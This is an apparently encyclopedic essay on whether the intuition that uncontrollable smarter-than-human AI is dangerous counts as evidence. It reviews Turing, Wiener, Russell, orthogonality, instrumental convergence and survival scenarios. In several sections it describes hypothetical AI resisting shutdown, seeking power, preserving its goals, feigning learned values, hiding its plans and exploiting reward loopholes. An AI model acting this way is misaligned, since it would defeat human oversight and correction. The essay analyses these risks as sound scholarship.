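# Is Something Smarter Than Us That We Cannot Control Dangerous? The Intuition and Its Weight as Evidence on AI Risk

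## The intuition and the terms needed to discuss it

The control intuition is the immediate judgement that something is dangerous if it is smarter than us and we cannot control it. It comes up most often in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because several companies are trying to build machines that outdo people at most kinds of thinking. Some people who worry about these machines start from this judgement and look for reasons afterwards. Others think it is a poor guide because anything powerful and unfamiliar would trigger it. The worry is older than the electronic computer, and two of its best-known statements come from Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, mathematicians who helped found the science of computing.

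### Early statements

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, traces the worry back to 1847, when Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, complained that calculating machines might one day mend their own defects and grind out ideas beyond human understanding. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) developed the idea much further. Butler imagined a country that had banned machinery after a civil war. The winning side argued that people were breeding their own successors and would end as "the inferior race", while the losing side replied that machines are only extra limbs and so part of the human body. Russell thinks Butler was unsure which side was right.

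*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, mainly argued against the claim that nobody can make a machine that thinks. Turing also said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so he expected them to outstrip human powers before long. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, and he named the novel *Erewhon* as the model.

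That sentence predicts a loss of control without calling it a danger. The word "danger" comes from a different talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports that no recording survives, but that Turing's script and the BBC's transcript do. In the talk, Turing supposed that a machine might think more intelligently than people, and asked where that would leave them. He thought that even if people kept the machines subservient, say by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species would feel "greatly humbled". He called the new danger "certainly something which can give us anxiety". So one of the harms he had in mind was humiliation, which people could suffer without losing control. Anyone who cites Turing for the control intuition is therefore combining the loss of control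 he predicted in one talk with the anxiety he expressed in the other.

Turing was also arguing against a rival judgement that many people found just as natural, that a machine can do only what its makers know how to order it to do. This saying goes back to Ada Lovelace's writing on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in the 1840s. Jones shows three speakers in the same BBC series disagreeing about it. Douglas Hartree accepted it, Max Newman had reservations, and Turing rejected what people usually took it to imply, arguing that programmers can give orders without knowing what they will lead to.

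Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the same assumption. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He then compared the machine's owner to a slave owner, who wants a slave to be both clever enough to help and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," Wiener wrote. He supposed that clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must often have dominated their duller masters. He named no such slave, so this is conjecture rather than a historical finding. Wiener still expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time. Much of his alarm was about speed, because a machine can finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing.

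Russell comes closest to stating the bare intuition when he writes that it takes little imagination to see that "making something smarter than yourself could be a bad idea". He says humans control their surroundings and other species because of their intelligence, so the thought of something more intelligent, whether robot or alien, "immediately induces a queasy feeling". He gives the example of gorillas, whose ancestors accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans around ten million years ago. Gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

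Russell poses the gorilla problem as a question, not as proof of an answer. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, he concedes that the comparison is inexact, since gorillas did not set out to design humans. Other writers have developed it into a full argument, the second species argument, but Russell's first presentation mostly helps readers feel the worry from the weaker side.

### The terms

Several of the words in these statements are loose in ordinary speech. The table gives each a fixed meaning.

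| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intuition | A judgement that seems true before, or without, any argument for it that the person can state | A walker balks at a rope bridge and cannot say what looks wrong |
| Technical analysis | Reasoning from explicit models, proofs, experiments or argued premises | An engineer calculates what load the ropes of that bridge will bear |
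| Agent | Anything that perceives and acts | A thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating |
| Capability | How well an agent achieves goals across many kinds of task | A neighbour can mend a car and also settle a quarrel, while a pocket calculator can only do sums |
| Control | Being able to direct, correct or stop another agent even when it would act otherwise | A driving instructor has a second brake pedal |
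| Alignment | A match between the goals an agent pursues and the goals of the people it acts for | A babysitter wants the children safe as much as the parents do, and behaves the same once they have left |
| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or a collapse or loss of power from which humanity never recovers | A village can rebuild after a flood, but not after the sea takes its land for good; here the village is all of humanity |

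"Smarter" is the least precise word in the intuition. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) explains that AI researchers settled on a practical notion of intelligence, in which a machine is more intelligent the better its actions serve the goals it has been given. He warns against treating intelligence as a single scale. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember, so he expects no single moment at which AI exceeds human intelligence. "Capability" is less likely to mislead because it refers to what an agent can get done. The capability gap is the difference in capability between the party that is supposed to be in control and the party it is supposed to control.

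Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, went further and concluded that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. If Russell is right, a gap in intelligence can matter a great deal even if the smarter side isn't better at everything. Strength is a separate matter from intelligence. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* notes that people use tools, numbers and cunning to manage elephants and tigers, which are far stronger than they are. The control intuition concerns an agent that would also be more cunning than people.

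Controlling a machine requires knowing when to stop it as well as being able to. Wiener compared the lack of this knowledge to ataxia, a disorder in which patients with sound muscles can still fall over because they no longer sense where their limbs are. Similarly, when a machine works faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He imagined the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have stopped it on any day of those six months, but he didn't know that he needed to.

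Alignment is a different safeguard, which Wiener described in the same article. If people start a machine they cannot interfere with in time, he wrote, they had better make sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they "really desire". Russell calls the failure to do this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then starved. The idea has since become mainstream. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, presents the alignment problem in its introductory chapter.

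Control and alignment can each exist without the other. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over the surgeon, who knows far more about the operation, but the patient is reasonably safe because they both want the same thing. A dog on a lead may want to bite the postman, but the postman is safe because the lead holds. People usually state the control intuition in terms of capability and control, and leave out alignment.

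### Judgement, argument and report

Someone who says "it would be smarter than us and we couldn't control it, so it's dangerous" may be expressing a bare judgement, making an argument, or reporting what people in general think. People can easily shift from one to another in the middle of a conversation, and each would count as evidence, if at all, for a different reason.

Russell's career offers a clear case of the bare judgement, because he held the belief before he had the reasons for it. In the account on Edge, he calls it "obvious" that building systems smarter than oneself raises an issue of control. Yet he says that in 1994, when he was already thinking about the issue, he did not have a good understanding of why exactly people would fail to control such systems. A judgement of this kind might still be informative. An experienced nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse can be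 informative before any test confirms it, because it tends to come when something is wrong. The judgement might also be worth very little, like the conviction of a nervous passenger who believes on every flight that the plane is about to fall. Its value depends on whether the people who make it would judge differently if the danger were not there.

An argument's strength depends on its premises and the link between them, not on what anyone feels or who puts it forward. In his 2022 essay, Russell restates Turing's prediction as a short argument: intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species; humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence; therefore humans face the problem of keeping power, for ever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. By "power" he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. The conclusion is that there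 is a problem to solve. To get from there to disaster, Russell adds the claim that the machines will pursue fixed objectives which their designers have specified imperfectly. Each step is open to challenge, and someone who has never felt uneasy about robots can still accept all of them.

Russell has also put the point as a challenge. In a podcast for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, he said that no one had come up with "even a plausible story" of how a less intelligent species could control more intelligent machines for ever (Russell and Woodson, 2020). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has similarly pointed out that real examples are scarce. This too is an argument, but it rests on the lack of an explanation, and a single good explanation would answer it.

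Saying that many people share the intuition is a claim about people. Turing made such a claim in his May 1951 broadcast, and Jones quotes the response of a reviewer, Martin Armstrong. Armstrong noted Turing's remark that many people dislike the idea of a thinking machine and ask where it would leave them. He wrote that he disliked the idea too, because he thought it misused the word "think" and not because it frightened him. A count of everyone who disliked the idea would have included Armstrong, but his dislike was not evidence of any danger. Opinion polls on AI have the same problem on a larger scale, since people can give the same answer for quite different reasons.

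Reports of the intuition are also weaker evidence when the people making them learned the view from one another. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Russell quotes all three, so the four are not independent witnesses. Popular culture may have spread the idea further. Russell recalls that he had seen *2001: A Space Odyssey* and a lot of *Star Trek* when he was young, and that stories of machine intelligence getting out of control were already old. But he says he was a straightforward techno-optimist at the time, so science fiction alone did not make him worry.

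Keeping the three apart helps avoid counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose someone feels uneasy about superhuman machines, finds an argument that fits the feeling, and then learns that most of their friends agree. This may be closer to one piece of evidence than three if the feeling made the argument seem stronger than it is and the friends got the same feeling from the same films.

### Why the question matters

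Very few people can follow the technical debate about AI in detail, and the specialists who can follow it disagree. If the control intuition has weight as evidence, people outside the debate have a reason for concern even before the specialists agree. Waiting for agreement could be dangerous. Wiener warned that people might come to understand a machine's workings only long after it had finished its task. If the intuition has no weight, much public worry about AI has little basis, and the case for concern depends on technical work that most of the public must take on trust.

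The answer also affects what people should do. Russell grants that superintelligent machines make one uneasy and that it is logically possible for them to take over the world. If that were all anyone knew, he writes, the only plausible response would be to try to curtail AI research, and specifically to ban general-purpose, human-level AI. He recoils from this, as he says most AI researchers do, and looks for the reason better AI might be bad, hoping that a known cause will have a remedy short of a ban. In the 2022 essay he estimates that a ban would give up $13.5 quadrillion, the present value of using such AI to bring the whole world up to a respectable standard of living. A society could therefore lose benefits on that scale by stopping AI because of a worthless intuition, or risk an existential catastrophe by ignoring a sound one.

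## What the intuition claims, premise by premise

Nobody can check a bare judgement step by step. To see where the control intuition might go wrong, it helps to write it out as an argument:

1. The capability premise: AI will be more capable than people in the ways that decide who gets their way.
2. The control premise: people will then be unable to control it.
3. The harm premise: what it does without their control will probably harm them.
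4. The conclusion: it is dangerous.

The bare intuition goes straight from "out of our control" to "dangerous", without the harm premise. But a patient under anaesthetic is fairly safe despite having no control over the surgeon, so someone who worries about AI has to explain why AI would differ from the surgeon.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "dangerous" can mean that something might well do great harm or that it probably will. Drivers call an icy road dangerous even though most people who drive on it arrive safely. Writers on AI differ in the same way. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) contrasts the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who hedges most of his claims and sees only the outlines of an argument for fearing catastrophe, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written that everyone dying is "the obvious thing that would happen".

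The premises support the weaker reading much more easily. Suppose someone gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold. The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. This person thinks every premise is probably true but can't conclude from them that AI will probably do great harm, which would require a chance of about 80 percent for each premise. A 34 percent chance of great harm is still enough to call AI dangerous, just as we would call a plane dangerous if it had a 34 percent chance of crashing.

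### Capability and the second species argument

The second species argument develops Russell's gorilla problem into a case for the capability premise. AI Impacts' 2024 list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, breaks it into steps. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better. If another "species" appeared with abilities superior to ours, it would come to dominate humans in the same way. AI will in effect be such a species, so it will dominate humans. The list names Russell, Bostrom, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as having discussed the argument favourably.

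The argument generalises from a single case, so a lot depends on why humans came to dominate other animals. AI Impacts gives the objection that it was plausibly because people can communicate and store what they learn in culture and artefacts, rather than because individual humans are clever. A brilliant person who grew up alone in a forest would not invent metallurgy, let alone dominate other animals. If the objection is right, a single machine cleverer than any one person might be in a similar position, facing billions of people with libraries, laws and armies.

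But AI systems can also share knowledge and cooperate. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe a route to danger they call "supernumerosity", in which millions of roughly human-level AI systems, none of them superhuman, run large parts of the economy and of weapons systems and end up in strategic competition with people. Such systems would not have to build a culture from nothing. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) notes that language models learn from text on nearly every area of human knowledge, although he is arguing against alarm.

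The reply shows that humans have no monopoly on culture, but it also changes the premise, which now requires a group of AI systems to exceed human capability and work together against people's wishes. Unlike gorillas, AI systems that learn from people's writing and work in people's companies share a culture with the people who own them, so it is not obvious that the systems would side with one another. Greater intelligence also does not always lead to dominance among animals. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them.

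### Control, by definition and by delegation

Some people think the control premise needs no evidence because it follows from what "intelligence" means. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay on an online forum, starts from the word's Latin roots, which it translates as "choose between". The essay defines intelligence as whatever lets an agent choose what happens even when others actively oppose it. By that definition, building something more intelligent than all humans would be the same as giving up control to it, and the essay adds that "there are no extra argument steps necessary".

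The inference is valid, but only because of the definition. If "more intelligent than us" means "able to get its way whatever we do", then "we could not control it" merely repeats the point. This makes the control premise impossible to deny, but also uninformative about the machines that companies are building. The dispute is then about whether someone will build a machine that can overrule all of humanity, and high scores in mathematics or programming would not settle that. The essay seems to accept this about language models, which it calls neither intelligent nor particularly dangerous. It also uses the ordinary meaning of "smarter" when it says that children have generally measured smarter than their parents. Under its own definition, this would mean that children can get their way whatever their parents do.

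The essay also argues, without relying on the definition, that a machine needs to be only slightly but consistently better at making decisions for its advantage to add up. The example is the video game Dota 2, in which ratings run from 0 to about 14,000 and an average player has 2,000 to 2,500. The essay estimates that every extra 1,500 points triples the odds that a player's team will win, so an extra 12,000 points multiplies the odds by 3⁸, or 6,561. The arithmetic is right, but a player 12,000 points above average is much more than slightly better. An edge of 1,500 points gives a 75 percent chance of winning an otherwise even game. Dota 2 also gives both teams an equal start, whereas people already own the power stations and the off switches.

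If capability just means skill at achieving goals, then the control premise is a factual claim and could be false. Weaker parties have sometimes controlled stronger ones. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the usual account of why people would fail with AI:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do.
2. The AI adopts further goals, such as staying switched on, because they help with almost any task.
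3. It improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people.
4. People notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to shut it down or change its goals, and it resists.
5. By then it can anticipate and counter whatever they try.

In this account, people lose control because the AI's goals clash with theirs. An AI that was content to be corrected would not resist, however capable it was. The control premise and the harm premise therefore depend on each other to some extent, and anyone who assigns them probabilities has to allow for that dependence.

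People might also lose control without any struggle. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, or just cheaper or faster, so people hand over most decisions where competence matters. The systems can also get hold of decisions nobody meant to give them, because they are good at manipulating situations. Eventually people no longer control the future. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2014 that direct control gets harder in a world where machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines.

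Ajeya Cotra, another researcher on AI risk, compares people to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. Many adults apply to run the company for him. He can't easily use interviews, work trials or references to distinguish those who have his interests at heart from those who only appear reasonable.

AI Impacts' main counterargument is that people already own software far superior to them, and it does not seem to have disempowered them. A driver who lets a route planner choose the roads still chooses where to go. Similarly, companies are more competent than individuals, who protect themselves by tracking which companies deserve trust and by making them compete. These are good replies as long as people can tell good service from bad, as a driver can by checking whether she has arrived. The heir, however, may not find out for decades that his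 manager has cheated him.

People who hand a decision over to AI lose control of it only when taking it back stops being practical. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect AI to become so deeply embedded in private life, culture and the economy that people will find its further development increasingly hard to resist. Delegation is a better argument for the control premise than the argument from definition because it does not require a machine that could defeat humanity in a contest. Its weakness is that it assumes people will keep handing over decisions after they notice where this is leading.

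### The orthogonality thesis

An AI could be more capable than people and outside their control without harming them, so the argument that it would be dangerous usually adds two claims about goals. One is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is true, people cannot count on a machine becoming kinder as it becomes more intelligent.

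Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the argument. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. But a machine that escapes human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level and threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, an improved version would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon find no principled reason why a machine that can think of all that could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

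Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine could think about its goals and still keep them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it does not switch. An exception might arise if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changed its goal, and promised it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. When the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine could not simply see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström replied that a machine which did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser.

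That reply protects the thesis much as the forum essay's definition protected the control premise. It is true of a pure paperclip maximiser, but it leaves open whether anyone will build one. Häggström also leaves moral realism unsettled. If some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, and if understanding such a truth is enough to make an agent act on it, a very intelligent machine might become good. Müller and Cannon note that Kant connected reason with moral motivation in this way and that Hume denied the connection.

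Müller and Cannon criticize the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They accept that highly capable AI with merely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, so someone could agree with everything they say and still call AI dangerous.

Even if the orthogonality thesis is correct, it describes only which minds are possible, not how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a "switcheroo" in which people defend the possibility of badly motivated AI and then treat it as likely. Gallow mentions a similar doubt, that an AI trained for a particular task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want.

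Some papers reject the thesis itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports that a language model showed an understanding of ethics and human intentions in handling the paperclip scenario, and takes this as a challenge to the thesis. Thorstad informally tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, using Russell's example. He gave it the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would induce tumours in everyone alive to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

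None of this refutes the thesis, because it is possible to understand a value without holding it, as a fraudster understands honesty. But the evidence does bear on how likely badly motivated AI is. If the training that makes AI systems capable also tends to make them behave decently, such AI is less likely than the range of possible minds alone would suggest. How much less likely is hard to judge from a model's output because, as Thorstad himself points out, a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to announce its plans.

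It also matters how far an AI's goals would have to stray before the result was a catastrophe. AI systems often exploit loopholes in the goals people give them. One agent, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. But *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) observes that most examples in earlier research are benign. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that slightly wrong values might be no worse than the ordinary differences between people's values.

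Grace also challenges Yudkowsky's well-known argument that human values are fragile, so that leaving out a single ingredient, such as boredom, could ruin the future. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks terrible, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. The comparison is persuasive for systems that learn the values in their training. It doesn't cover a system that only pretends to have learned them, a possibility Grace raises herself.

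### Instrumental convergence

The orthogonality thesis allows for machines with harmless goals, such as calculating the digits of pi. If instrumental convergence is true, even this machine would be a threat. Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, and acquiring technology and resources. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A machine that wants more digits of pi could use more computers, and computers take energy and materials that people also need. Power would help such machines pursue their goals, so the argument does not assume that they have a human love of dominance.

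Several philosophers accept that such things would often be useful and deny that this tells us what an AI will do. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values his time more. Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
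- They would be likely to pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose its own power.

Most people pursue money to some extent, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Thorstad argues that only the claim about humanity losing its power implies catastrophe, and that the leading arguments for that claim, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, do not establish it.

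Gallow also tested the thesis with decision theory. He imagined Sia, a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked whether being rational would make some of her choices more likely than chance. Even a slight increase would count. If Sia has four options, chance is 25 percent, so 26 percent would be enough. He found that she would tend to leave less to chance, to keep her desires as they are, and to make choices that give her more choices later. He found no such tendency for the other items on Bostrom's list, which include survival and acquiring resources. For example, if Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only delay the delivery.

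Gallow concludes that these tendencies support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best. But he assumes, for the sake of argument, that Sia's desires are random. Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, so a real system might be much safer than Sia, or more dangerous, for instance if companies reward it for making as much money as possible.

The critics disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. Gallow thinks it would tend to, and Häggström's paperclip maximiser depends on it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require this, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so is not neglecting a goal it has. A commenter on a forum post about the paper replied that AI will plausibly protect its preferences anyway, since people roughly do and nobody has a good plan for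 building very useful AI that doesn't. If the commenter is right, how developers build AI matters more than the theory of rationality.

Another question is what it means for one thing to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) argues that Bostrom's argument requires an answer, and that none of the existing accounts supports the conclusion that AI is dangerous.

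Grace questions whether AI systems would be the kind of agent the argument describes. An agent that always does whatever best serves its goal has a reason to want control over nearly everything. But she thinks many useful systems could work towards a goal without always doing whatever best serves it. She imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It makes plans and forecasts, but it never builds nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour. Short-term goals would also limit the danger. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources.

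Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence. He represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events, and asks what a rational agent would do if its final goals were drawn at random. On several definitions of power, he finds that power is useful for most goals. But he also proves that no such definition ranks all the options an agent might face, so in many situations knowing that power is useful does not help predict what the agent will choose. Prediction improves when the agent has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. The size of the capability gap therefore matters for the harm premise as well, because a weak AI with odd goals would gain little from a bid for power, while a far more capable one might gain almost everything it wanted.

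*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal is, but concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". An incentive is enough to support the claim that AI might well do great harm, provided there is serious doubt that developers can remove or outweigh it. The claim that AI probably will do great harm requires a prediction, which instrumental convergence alone does not provide.

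### Ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Their first premise corresponds to the capability premise, and their second combines the control and harm premises. They then identify four main ways people could survive.

| Way to survive | What happens | Premise that fails | Main challenge |
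| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough | Capability | Progress so far, and the talent and money behind it, suggest that AI will keep improving |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Capability | Developers are in a race, so the whole world would have to agree |
| Alignment | AI has no goal that would lead it to destroy people | Harm | AI and people would compete for scarce resources and over who is in charge |
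| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy them | Control | Every safety measure can fail, and small risks build up over time |

An AI counts as aligned here if it has no reason to destroy people, even if it doesn't care about them. It might be interested only in obscure mathematics, or it might leave to explore space. The argument is that such an indifferent AI would be of no use to the companies that built it, so they would go back to work on something they could exploit.

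Their doubts about oversight depend heavily on their time horizon of a few thousand years. If the risk of destruction were one in a thousand each year, the chance of surviving 3,000 years would be only about 5 percent, but the chance of surviving 30 years would be 97 percent. A reader mainly concerned with the coming decades can accept much of their argument and be less pessimistic. They also separate control from harm more sharply than the intuition does. They would count humanity as having survived if AI governed the world but left people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

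The estimated risk is the product of the chances that each of the four ways of surviving fails, assuming that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each a 90 percent chance of success gets a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI destroys humanity. Someone who gives each a 50 percent chance should expect humanity to survive, but should still put the risk of its destruction at 1 in 16. If each has a 10 percent chance, the risk is about 66 percent. Nobody has measured these inputs, so the results only show what follows from a given set of opinions.

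Carlsmith divides the argument into more premises. In his version, as Thorstad presents it, people will be able to build powerful AI agents by 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people, their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and the loss will be an existential catastrophe. The premise about incentives explains why anyone would build something they could not control, which the control intuition leaves out.

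### Four test cases

Familiar examples show what each premise contributes.

| Example | More capable? | Out of control? | Harmful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A chess engine | Only at chess | No | No |
| A hurricane | No, it has no goals | Yes | Yes |
| A parent, as seen by a toddler | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hostile genius in a prison cell | Yes in ability, no in power | Not while the cell holds | Yes, if free |

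A chess engine can beat any human player, but its owner can stop it mid-game by closing the laptop. The capability premise requires ability across many kinds of task, so the engine doesn't meet it or the other two premises. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that seeks more computing power and electricity to play better. Müller and Cannon point out that such a machine is a threat only because it can think about things other than chess moves.

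Something can be dangerous without meeting the capability premise. A hurricane has no intelligence, but it kills people and nobody can direct or stop it. The premise matters for AI mainly because it gives people a reason to expect that control will fail. A capable opponent might also react to what people do, whereas a hurricane will not change course to follow people who study the forecast and leave.

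A toddler cannot outwit her parents or stop them from carrying her to bed, so the capability and control premises both hold. She is safe because her parents care about her. She might think she is being harmed at bedtime or when a doctor vaccinates her, which suggests the weaker party is not always a good judge of what harms it. The adults around Cotra's eight-year-old heir are just as much more capable than he is, but he has no such reason to trust them.

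The prisoner is the hardest case. He is cleverer than his guards and wishes them harm, yet they control him as long as the cell holds. The forum essay's definition implies that he is not more intelligent than the guards, because they decide what happens, but that is surely not what most people mean by "intelligent". Most people would call him dangerous while he is locked up, because he might well do great harm if someone made a mistake. Delegating work to him makes such a mistake more likely. If he is good with figures, the governor may ask him to do the prison's accounts and later to plan the guards' shifts, and by then the cell may do little to contain him.

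## Cases in which weaker parties have controlled stronger ones

The guards in that prison control a man cleverer than they are, but Geoffrey Hinton has said there are "very few examples" of something more intelligent being controlled by something less intelligent. He told CNN's Jake Tapper this on 2 May 2023, the day after news broke that he was leaving Google. As Korn reports in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, he was explaining why he feared machines that could program their way around restrictions and manipulate people.

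In the Spectator interview *‘We may be history’* (6 May 2023), Hinton said the only case he knew of a weaker party controlling a stronger one was a baby controlling its mother. He also gave reasons why the example might not carry over to AI. A mother is "wired so that she can't stand the baby crying", she cares about the baby's welfare, and the gap in intelligence between them is smaller than the one he expects between machines and people.

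In a later version, which LBC quotes, Hinton asked how many examples people know of more intelligent things controlled by "much less intelligent things". The word "much" makes the claim harder to refute, because a manager slightly less clever than her staff is a counterexample to what he told CNN but not to this version.

A weaker party can also disrupt a stronger one without controlling it. When the Spectator's interviewer could not think of a case of a weaker party in control, Hinton brought up Covid, a virus with no intelligence that had disrupted billions of people's lives, and said that it was "not in charge".

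### Animals, babies and natural selection

Russell's gorillas have no say in what humans do to them, and both the harm they suffered and their recovery came from what people wanted. People cut down their forests and hunted them. Since the 1980s other people have protected mountain gorillas, whose numbers have grown.

Gorillas never controlled humans, whether by training them, paying them or being able to switch them off. Their history illustrates well how a less capable species can fare when it depends on a more capable one, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people, who start out in control of AI, would lose that control.

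Elephants and beetles, which AI Impacts cites against the second species argument, are not an example of a weaker party controlling a stronger one, since neither rules the other. Elephants also have little to gain from ruling insects and no means of doing it. Farmers do have something to gain from controlling beetles, and they kill them by the million.

Hinton's own example doesn't fit the word "control" very well. A baby in a highchair keeps dropping his spoon so that his mother will pick it up, and Hinton thinks the baby is trying to get control of her. The baby does influence his mother, but she will stop picking up the spoon when she has had enough. Like the toddler whose parents carry her to bed, he is safe mostly because his mother cares about him. If she didn't, he could do nothing about it, and his safety would depend on relatives, neighbours or a court, all of whom are as capable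 as she is. The arrangement usually ends well because he grows up and the capability gap closes.

By 2025 Hinton was using the example as a plan. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a conference talk in Las Vegas in which Hinton called the mother and baby "the only model we have" and urged companies to give AI maternal instincts. He expects most machines with such instincts would choose to keep them, because they would not want people to die. This is plausible if agents tend to preserve their goals, but somebody has to give machines the instinct first. Evolution gave it to mothers, and a year later Hinton was still describing how to give it to machines as something people "have to figure out".

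Child kings are closer to what people usually mean by control, because they have formal authority over adults who know far more than they do. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, at nine months old. His uncle Humphrey, Duke of Gloucester, wanted to govern as regent, but the other lords refused him full power and ruled through a council until Henry began to rule for himself in 1437. Edward V became king in 1483, at 12. His uncle Richard, also Duke of Gloucester, arrested the boy's main supporters and took the throne in less than three months, and Edward disappeared. Edward was much more capable than the infant Henry, so his own abilities don't explain why he did worse. Henry had several powerful lords who were willing and able to hold his uncle back.

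In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) discusses natural selection as a controller with no intelligence. It gave people a strong desire for sex, which for most of human history reliably led to children, whether or not people were trying to have them. Contraception then let people have the pleasure without the pregnancy, and in many rich countries women now have fewer than two children on average. Agar uses this example to show why controlling something smarter than oneself looks so hard, but he argues that people should still expect to control AI that is smarter than they are.

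AI developers also shape a system by rewarding behaviour, and the system may find a loophole, as the agent with the bucket and the tomatoes did. But natural selection has no way to detect a loophole and responds only over generations, while developers can watch what a system does and retrain it within weeks. So the comparison is most worrying for systems that hide what they are doing or act too fast for anyone to follow.

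### States, companies and armies

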